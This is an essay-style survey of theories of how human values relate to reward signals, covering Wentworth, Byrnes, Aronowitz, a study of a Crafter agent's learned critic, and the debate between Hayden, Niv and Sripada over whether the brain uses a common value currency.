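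Another prediction is that people who aren't sure their reward signals are accurate should hesitate to give up other options irreversibly, as paul dfr (apparently de Font-Reaulx) argues in an online comment. Suppose the singer is 80% sure that singing is good after her first rehearsal, and wonders whether to leave her job for it. If a singing career is worth 10 when singing is good and −10 when it isn't, leaving now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If she could find out by waiting a year, losing 1 by the delay, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. An agent that valued the signal itself might also wait if it was unsure how singing would feel in future, but if it knew exactly, it would have nothing left to find out.

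Wentworth and Lorell suggest a different test in *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. There is no real Harry Potter, but people can learn new things about him and be wrong about him, because the books describe the same boy from one page to the next. Having a concept of him makes the books much easier to predict or summarize. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a person's values are likewise real to the extent that they help summarize the reward signals that reach her brain.

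For instance, suppose someone spends 50 evenings with friends and 50 alone, and reward is high on half of the 100 evenings and low on the rest. Recording the evenings one by one takes 100 bits, where a bit is one yes-or-no answer. Now suppose reward is high on 90% of the evenings with friends and 10% of the evenings alone. Anyone who knows that she values company can record just the exceptions, which takes about 47 bits. If stating that rule takes another 10 bits, the total is 57. If company makes no difference to her reward, the rule saves nothing and the total is 110.

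They use the same test to separate a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. Pregnancy and ageing may alter a person's reward signals for years, so that two sets of values summarize the signals better than one. But someone may think he values power enough to do almost anything for it, and then feel more squeamish than he expected about trampling on others to get it. If he would have felt that way all along, he was only wrong about his values. The test also applies to the rats at the salt lever, whose values seem to have changed overnight if we record only their reactions to salt. Once we include the state of their bodies, we can say that they valued a balanced body throughout.

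The paper acknowledges that people's reward signals might not fit any such summary, so the claim could be false. But even if the signals did fit one, that would not establish evidentialism. A list of the things that trigger innate reward would also summarize the signals, even if nobody were estimating a hidden quantity. A fit would show that the signals have a pattern, but we would need other evidence that the pattern is what a person pursues.

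### Pleasure and desire

Psychological hedonism holds that people ultimately seek only pleasure and the absence of pain. Nativism is close to this view if innate reward signals are pleasures, but they may not be. In Berridge and Robinson's theory, "liking" does not need dopamine, while separate experiments suggest that dopamine prediction errors cause learning. In a chapter of his dissertation, de Font-Reaulx argues that pleasant experience is empirically implausible as the biological form of the reward signal. paul dfr adds that strong desires don't always come with strong feelings. Having a room to sleep in matters a great deal to him, but he feels very little when he thinks about it.

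Timothy Schroeder separates desire from pleasure in a different way in his book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004). People who want something usually pursue it, enjoy getting it, and learn from getting it. Schroeder argues that only the connection with learning makes their state a desire. On his view, a father wants his daughter to be safe for her own sake if his brain uses its representation of her safety to drive the reward signal. Pleasure is then a sense that one's desires are being satisfied more than expected, so people can feel it only if they already want other things.

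Reward is central to Schroeder's theory, but it isn't the thing people want. On this view, the father wants his daughter to be safe, not the reward signal. Like the goal-based view, the theory has to explain how a learned concept such as safety came to drive the signal. It also has to distinguish reward from signs of reward. A trained monkey's dopamine neurons respond to the light that comes before the juice, but the monkey presumably doesn't want the light for its own sake.

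Peter Carruthers (2023) defends evaluativism, a theory of valence on which the pleasantness of an experience represents goodness and its unpleasantness represents badness. People sense this value roughly as they sense how large or loud something is, without putting a number on it. The main rival theory, imperativism, treats valence as more like a command to have more or less of the experience. Unlike hedonism, evaluativism allows that one can want a friend's recovery itself, because a pleasant thought about the recovery represents the recovery as good. This is close to evidentialism, though de Font-Reaulx treats the reward signal and felt pleasure as separate.

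The accounts disagree most clearly about a drug that produces intense pleasure and a strong reward signal but does nothing else.

| Account | What people ultimately want | What the drug offers someone who knows how it works |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Exactly what she wants |
| Nativism | Innate reward signals | Exactly what she wants |
| Goal-based view | Whatever their goals are | Nothing, unless feeling good is one of her goals |
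| Schroeder | Whatever their brains represent as rewards | Nothing, if the drug acts on the signal directly |
| Carruthers | What seems good to them | An impression of goodness that may be false |
| Evidentialism | Basic value | Misleading evidence |

Many people who know exactly how a drug works take it anyway. Hedonists and nativists can easily explain this. De Font-Reaulx compares the signal a drug produces to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. But a craving often persists despite that knowledge and still controls what the person does.

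### Wentworth and Byrnes

Wentworth and Byrnes disagree about how beliefs of this kind could control behaviour. In *What Is the Alignment Problem?* (2025), Wentworth proposes that the brain tries to find a simple explanation for its reward signals. If sports cars keep bringing reward that nothing else accounts for, the brain infers that sports cars are valuable. These inferences belong to the world model, alongside beliefs about the weather and the price of cars, so ordinary facts can change them. Part of Wentworth's evidence is that people say "I thought I wanted that, but it was disappointing", as if they had been wrong about a fact.

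He and Lorell give the example of someone who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, and enjoys them. When she learns that they are ant larvae, she feels disgusted and thinks less of them. Then she reflects that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths, which explains her disgust whether or not the dish is good. So she partly returns to her old opinion, though she may still feel queasy.

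Byrnes agrees that people's desires change as they learn and think, but doubts that they converge on a fixed set of real values. He also asks how an estimate in the world model could lead to action. For a high score to make a person act, whatever holds the score must be connected to decisions. If it is one variable among millions in a learned world model, something has to pick out the right variable, and the model might not contain one that fits. In his own theory, the critic is outside the world model and is connected to decisions from the start. An adult's world model may include a representation of the critic, but he distinguishes this from the critic itself, just as a person's mental picture of her arm is distinct from her arm.

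Wentworth replied that the part of the world model that deals with values probably has a lot of innate structure, though he doesn't yet know what it is. He also clarified that only an estimate of a person's values is in the mind. The values themselves are what the estimate is about, and they may not correspond to anything in the world. He tentatively gave up his view that estimated values drive decisions directly, because people sometimes do things that they can see, even at the time, go against their values.

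If a person's estimate of her values doesn't directly drive her decisions, something else must, and Byrnes's critic is an obvious candidate. Such cases would be a bigger problem for de Font-Reaulx's version, because he holds that estimates of basic value regulate motivation.

Byrnes explains the same cases differently. Someone who stays in bed after the alarm, even though he will have to walk to work in the rain if he misses his train, would probably say that this goes against his values. As in the smoker's case, Byrnes says the man wants the soft pillow but dislikes the thought of himself staying in bed. On this view, a value is something that appeals to a person both in itself and when he thinks of himself pursuing it. Wentworth agrees that this kind of reflection is central to people's values, but he uses the word more broadly, counting even scratching an itchy nose as a minor value. He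 adds that when something appeals in only one of these ways, the brain may take this as a sign that some of its reward signals are unreliable.

Wentworth and Byrnes also interpret drugs differently. Wentworth thinks that a person who feels a rush and knows she has taken something will usually conclude that the drug is interfering with her reward signals. Byrnes points out that some people instead say the drug is wonderful and plan to take it again. He thinks people differ because some find the thought of themselves taking the drug attractive and others don't, and that those who call the rush a false signal may do so because they already dislike that thought. He gives the example of someone whose allergy pill makes her increasingly sleepy. At first she resents the pill for interfering with her plans, but at some point she just wants to go to bed, even though she still knows the pill is making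 her tired.

Byrnes's explanation better fits the sleepy woman and people who act against what they believe they value. Wentworth's explanation better fits the person who decides that escamoles are fine after all, since she still has the feeling but has corrected for it. Wentworth also predicts that when people say their values have changed, they have usually changed their minds about values they had all along. He concedes that this is hard to check by asking, because most people don't keep track of the difference. Researchers could instead have ambitious twenty-year-olds imagine ruining a colleague to get ahead, and record their heart rate, their expression and what they say. If those who later renounced ambition had been the most uncomfortable at twenty, that would be evidence for Wentworth's prediction.

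## Can values be separated from the world model?

Wentworth places people's estimates of their values inside the world model, while Byrnes keeps the critic outside it. Both still distinguish what a person believes about the world from whatever makes parts of it attractive. Dreamer has separate networks for its world model and its critic, but the two may be harder to separate in people.

### Meat or dairy

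The philosopher Sara Aronowitz thinks that some of a person's values lie in how they divide up their options. In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* (2024), she imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and followed its rules, including the one against mixing meat and dairy. Masha later became an atheist, and her feelings and choices now fit a secular life. But when she plans lunch, she still asks whether to have meat or dairy. She also plans the Sabbath separately from the rest of the week and treats each day as starting at sunset.

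Questions like Masha's define a state space, the set of situations and options that an agent reasons about. Suppose that spicy chicken is worth 9 to her, roast beef 3, spicy paneer 8 and macaroni cheese 6. She chooses the kind of dish with the higher average value, then cooks whichever dish of that kind she has the ingredients for. If she asks "meat or dairy?", meat averages 6 and dairy 7, so she chooses dairy and gets 7 on average. If she asks "spicy or mild?", spicy averages 8.5 and mild 4.5, so she chooses spicy and gets 8.5 on average. The question changes what she eats even though her tastes stay the same.

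Aronowitz argues against the view that a person's values consist entirely of reward signals and the estimates learned from them. She first claims that a state space contains information about values that current rewards don't. For example, Masha sorts food into meat and dairy when she plans her meals. No one could predict this from what she enjoys today alone, but someone who saw it might guess that she was once religious.

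Aronowitz argues that these divisions have causes besides current reward that we can understand. She cites experiments in which people watch videos and press a key whenever they think a new event has begun. People mostly agree, and tend to mark a boundary when, for example, the action moves indoors. But a 2018 study found that French speakers were more likely than German speakers to mark one when a moving object changed direction, a point where French tends to use a new verb. Aronowitz knows of no experiment on whether abandoned values survive in the same way. She expects they do, because memory stores these divisions and is often slow to update.

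She concludes that the divisions are part of valuing. If current reward neither produces nor predicts them, she sees no good reason to treat them as a mere reflection of it. On her view, Masha is ambivalent, because in one sense Masha no longer cares about mixing meat and dairy and in another she still does.

### What a representation is worth

A defender of the simpler view could reply that reward determines which divisions are useful, so the state space adds nothing of its own. Aronowitz takes this reply seriously and states it as a formula:

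worth of c = U(π_c) − C(c)

Here c is a way of representing a problem, and π_c is the best plan the agent can make with it. U is the expected utility of following that plan, and C is the penalty for the computing involved.

The formula works well for an agent that somebody designs. An agent rewarded for getting out of a hedge maze quickly may need to represent the maze only as a flat grid. One that trims the hedges has to represent their height, and one that clears the paths has to represent how heavy the obstacles are. Anyone could guess each agent's job from its representation. But the designers chose the reward first and worked out the representation from it, so Aronowitz accepts that all of these agents' values are in the reward.

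She doesn't think people work this way. Someone who recalculated the best state space whenever her values changed would use a lot of effort, and would have to translate what she already knew into the new terms. It could also be risky, since new divisions might change her values, which would change the divisions again. If her old values later came back, the work would have been wasted. (An ideal agent with no such limits might not need a state space of this kind, and Aronowitz's argument doesn't apply to it.)

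However, the formula can explain Masha better than this suggests. Suppose the meat-or-dairy question takes 0.5 units of effort and the spicy-or-mild question takes 1. The old question is then worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 and the new one 8.5 − 1 = 7.5, so she should switch. But if breaking the habit raises the effort for the new question to 3, it is worth only 8.5 − 3 = 5.5, and she does better to keep the old one. Aronowitz is right that we can't predict this from Masha's current rewards alone, because the effort of switching depends on her past. But the old question would then be left over from her old values, and she could keep asking it without still holding them.

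### Only a habit of attention?

Perhaps, then, Masha just has a habit of attention. This reply is hard to dismiss, because the French speakers' way of dividing events also has an intelligible cause other than current reward, and nobody would conclude that they value changes of direction. Aronowitz could answer that Masha's division, unlike theirs, came from something she valued. But that origin isn't enough to show that the division still expresses a value, since atheists say "goodbye" without ambivalence even though it began as "God be with you".

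Having Masha plan her meals by a different question for a month could test the reply. If the old question was only a habit, she should lose it without minding. Unease would suggest that something about the distinction still matters to her, but it could come from a cached value she hasn't unlearned, which the simpler view already allows for. As Aronowitz describes her, Masha feels no such unease, so habit explains her case at least as well as ambivalence does.

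Another of Aronowitz's examples is more convincing. Hamza always picks the best option for birds among those he considers. When he buys windows, he chooses double panes over single because they are slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating would make far more difference, but it never occurs to him to choose between coated and uncoated windows. If he plans like this all the time, it seems wrong to say that he cares about birds as much as anyone could. Aronowitz cites Jeffrey Seidman's argument that part of caring about someone is paying attention to their interests. A father who would do anything for his daughter, but never wonders whether she is unhappy, lacks part of what we mean by caring.

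Aronowitz also describes Zaid, who doesn't care about birds but picks up bird-related distinctions from planning things with his brother. She thinks this gives him some reason to start caring about them, though she isn't sure others will find that intuitive. If she is right, culture could change values through concepts, as Sotala suggested. But if the brother had been obsessed with betting odds, Zaid would have picked up betting distinctions just as easily, and it is hard to see why they would give him a reason to care about gambling.

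Hamza's case suggests that a person's values, in the everyday sense, include some of what she notices. We can still separate reward from the state space in the technical sense. The lunch calculation did this by keeping the worth of each dish fixed while the question changed. But knowing someone's reward function and every fact she knows isn't enough to predict what she will choose.

### What a critic knows

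The critic is also hard to separate from knowledge of the world, because it predicts future reward, which depends on how the world works. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) ask how much of this knowledge a critic learns when it is trained only to predict reward. They trained an agent to play Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, using PPO, the standard algorithm that Dreamer outperformed, which has no world model. The agent earns one point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or a diamond. It also gains 0.1 points when its health rises and loses 0.1 when its health falls.

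The researchers froze the agent after ten billion training steps and recorded 10,000 games. They then edited one feature of the agent's observations at a time, for example by turning a diamond into plain stone, and checked how the critic's estimate changed. Before each test, they used the game's rules to decide which version of the scene should have the higher value.

| What the researchers edited | What they expected of the critic | Cases | Expectation met |
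|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond present or not; iron pickaxe or not | Highest value with both | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron present or not; stone pickaxe or not | Highest value with both | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| Plant ripe or unripe | Higher value when ripe | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Water in view or not, at different levels of health and thirst | Water adds most when the agent is weak and thirsty | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| Cow in view or not, at different levels of health and hunger | Cow adds most when the agent is weak and hungry | 9,692 | 83.2% |
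| Items carried early and late in a game, swapped | Lower value with the late items | 10,000 | 89.1% |

The diamond result is well above chance, since a critic that ranked the four versions at random would put the right one first only a quarter of the time. It also shows that the critic had learned that a diamond and an iron pickaxe matter in combination. The agent can mine a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, but carrying more items usually lowers the critic's estimate. If the critic simply added a separate value for each item, say 1 for a diamond and −0.1 for a pickaxe, it would score a diamond with a pickaxe at 0.9 and a diamond without one at 1. Instead, it nearly always scored the diamond with the pickaxe higher.

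Extra items lower the estimate because each achievement earns a point only once. The agent has no memory of earlier steps, so the critic apparently uses what the agent is carrying to judge how many points are left. Once the agent has earned most of them, the estimate is close to zero and sometimes negative. Losing a unit of health subtracts 0.1, and regaining it ten steps later adds only about 0.09 after discounting, so merely staying alive can have a slightly negative value. In 69% of games, the agent walked into lava, which ends the game without a penalty. The rewards and discounting explain this behavior, which Naderi and colleagues call depression, without assuming that the agent has moods. Another agent, trained with a penalty of 2 for dying, stopped walking into lava.

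As in the salt experiment, the agent valued water and food more when it needed them. But unlike the rats, it had experienced these needs many times in training, so its critic could learn the connection between need and value.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model. This is true if any knowledge of how the world works counts as a world model. But they also describe a world model as something that lets an agent predict the future, and their tests don't show that the critic can do this. A critic only has to estimate how much reward will follow. If standing by a ripe plant and standing by a diamond with the right pickaxe lead to the same total reward, the critic can give both the same value, whereas a world model has to predict a meal in one case and a diamond in the other. The critic could pass the diamond test by storing a rule that being near a diamond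 with the right pickaxe is worth a point.

The critic also fails where knowing the rules should help. An agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, but the critic typically gives a scene with stone a lower value when the agent has the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues think the critic's tendency to assign lower values when the agent has extra items outweighs the rule. They tested the diamond rule only in scenes where the agent was about to mine a diamond, and they trained the main agent only once, so another training run might produce a critic with different shortcuts.

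A stricter test would change a rule of the game, such as letting stone pickaxes mine diamonds, and have the agent discover the change in one corner of the map. If the critic's estimates then changed across the whole map without further practice, that would be much better evidence that the critic contains a model. Researchers tried a similar test, called local change adaptation, on the second version of Dreamer, but they changed the reward instead of a rule.

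This agent mixes value estimates and knowledge in one network, but the reward function is separate. The game awards one point for the first diamond regardless of what the critic has learned, and the designers could raise that to ten points without changing how diamonds are mined.

### Does the brain put a number on things?

Both challenges so far concern where the brain stores its estimates of value, and they assume that it makes such estimates. In 2021 Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv questioned that assumption in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They doubt that the brain routinely gives each option a number on a single scale for everything from food to leisure. By "value" they mean the worth of a single item, which is closer to what this account has called reward than to a sum of future rewards.

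People can often choose without giving each option a number for its overall value. A thirsty person can tell that an orange would help more than a car without working out what either is worth. When people choose a flat, they may compare rents first and look at the neighbourhood only if the rents are similar. Laboratory studies suggest that people tend to compare options one feature at a time, instead of evaluating one option fully before looking at the next. Such shortcuts can make someone prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which would be impossible if their preferences followed a fixed number for each option.

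Hayden and Niv also reinterpret the recordings that seem to show value in the brain. In a 1999 experiment, neurons in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These responses look more like a preference between the two rewards than a value assigned to each one separately. Later studies found some more stable responses, but most neurons in the region show no relationship with value, and some of the rest fire less as value rises. Because experiments use only a few rewards, neurons that only identify each reward could produce this mix of responses by chance.

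They think people may instead learn directly what to do. In a 2015 study by Stefano Palminteri and colleagues, people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When they later had to choose between the worse of the winning options and the better of the losing ones, they tended to pick the one that sometimes lost over the one that sometimes won. This makes sense if they had learned to pick one option and avoid the other within each pair, but not if they had learned what each option was worth.

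### The case for a common currency

Chandra Sripada replies to these arguments in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* (2026), part of his defence of what he calls the valuationist model, which he set out in 2025. De Font-Reaulx summarises that model as the claim that minds carry simple, non-conceptual representations of value. In his talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada makes clear that he means value in the technical sense.

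Part of his evidence comes from brain scans, which show that activity in the ventral striatum and part of the medial prefrontal cortex rises with the expected value of food, money, attractive faces and moral outcomes. This activity also predicts how people trade these things off against one another. Because it covers such different things, it is better evidence for a common scale than a response to one kind of juice. But attention also rises with value, as may other things that influence choice, so the scans can't show that people choose by comparing these signals.

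Sripada also asks how the brain could manage so many trade-offs without a common scale. Twenty goods make 190 pairs. If one good gets worse, a brain that stored every comparison would have to revise 19 of them, while a brain that stored a value for each good would revise one number. This is a good reason for a brain to have a common scale, though shortcuts might work well enough that it never needed one.

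The disagreement is clearest over policy-gradient methods, which adjust an agent's tendencies to act without storing the value of each action. A basic version uses the rule

θ ← θ + αR ∇ log π(a|s)

where π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and θ is the set of numbers that determine such probabilities. The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which θ has to move to make the action more likely. R is the discounted reward that followed the action, and α is the learning rate.

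Hayden and Niv point out that if an agent directly learns tendencies to choose actions, those tendencies can't be read as values. If four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the agent may end up always choosing the third. Its tendencies then wouldn't show that the fourth is just as good, or that the second is better than the first.

Sripada replies that the agent still needs value in order to learn. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) makes the same point, and the dinner with a friend shows why. Going to the shop brings an immediate reward of −1, so a cook who learned from that alone would stop going. To learn to go, she has to use the value of the whole evening, 7.1. Afterwards she can forget the number and keep only the tendency to go.

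Hayden and Niv can accept most of this. They acknowledge that adding up different rewards requires a common measure, and that some of the methods they favour use a critic to learn the values of states. Sripada distinguishes a currency that people use while learning from one they use while choosing. This distinction answers the objection about policy gradients, but a common currency in learning doesn't show that people compare values when they choose. He also argues that in some cases where people seem to choose without a common currency, they use one to select between strategies or brain systems. That would allow people to use shortcuts and still have a common currency, but the claim needs separate evidence, since people might also pick their shortcuts by habit.

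Fox and Loewenstein think the debate should move to the assumptions behind the framework, such as that agents don't mind risk and discount the future at a constant rate. The formula for impatience, R/(1 + kD), contradicts the second assumption. If people don't maximise a discounted sum of rewards, their brains may not represent value in the standard sense, whichever method they use to learn. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* proposes that people can compare options only with respect to something more specific than overall value, such as a current goal. A concert and a salad might be comparable as ways to feel better this evening, but have no overall values to compare.

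The salt experiment suggests that behavior can't be explained entirely without value. Tendencies learned from past reward would have kept the rats away from the salt lever, so they must have evaluated it afresh, though they only needed to find it attractive, not to compare its value with that of sugar. The people who bid for tea jelly put a price on a food they had never tasted, but they may have worked it out only because the researchers asked. The brain can therefore evaluate what it imagines, as the theory requires, without storing a comparable value for everything.

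Hayden and Niv suggest a test for a true common scale. If neurons represent value, they should respond the same way to a single offer of 0.10 ml of juice and to two offers of 0.05 ml in a combination the monkey has never seen. In 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had tried this.

Even if the brain has a common scale, the reward that feeds it may depend on the world model. In his talk, Sripada describes a boy who becomes attached to the Detroit Lions football team through enjoying time with his father and friends and watching athletic people. From then on, the team itself produces reward signals. Sripada says the reward function must be fixed in advance, but in people he takes this to mean that they are born with a basis for forming attachments. The boy still has to learn that the team exists before it can become rewarding.
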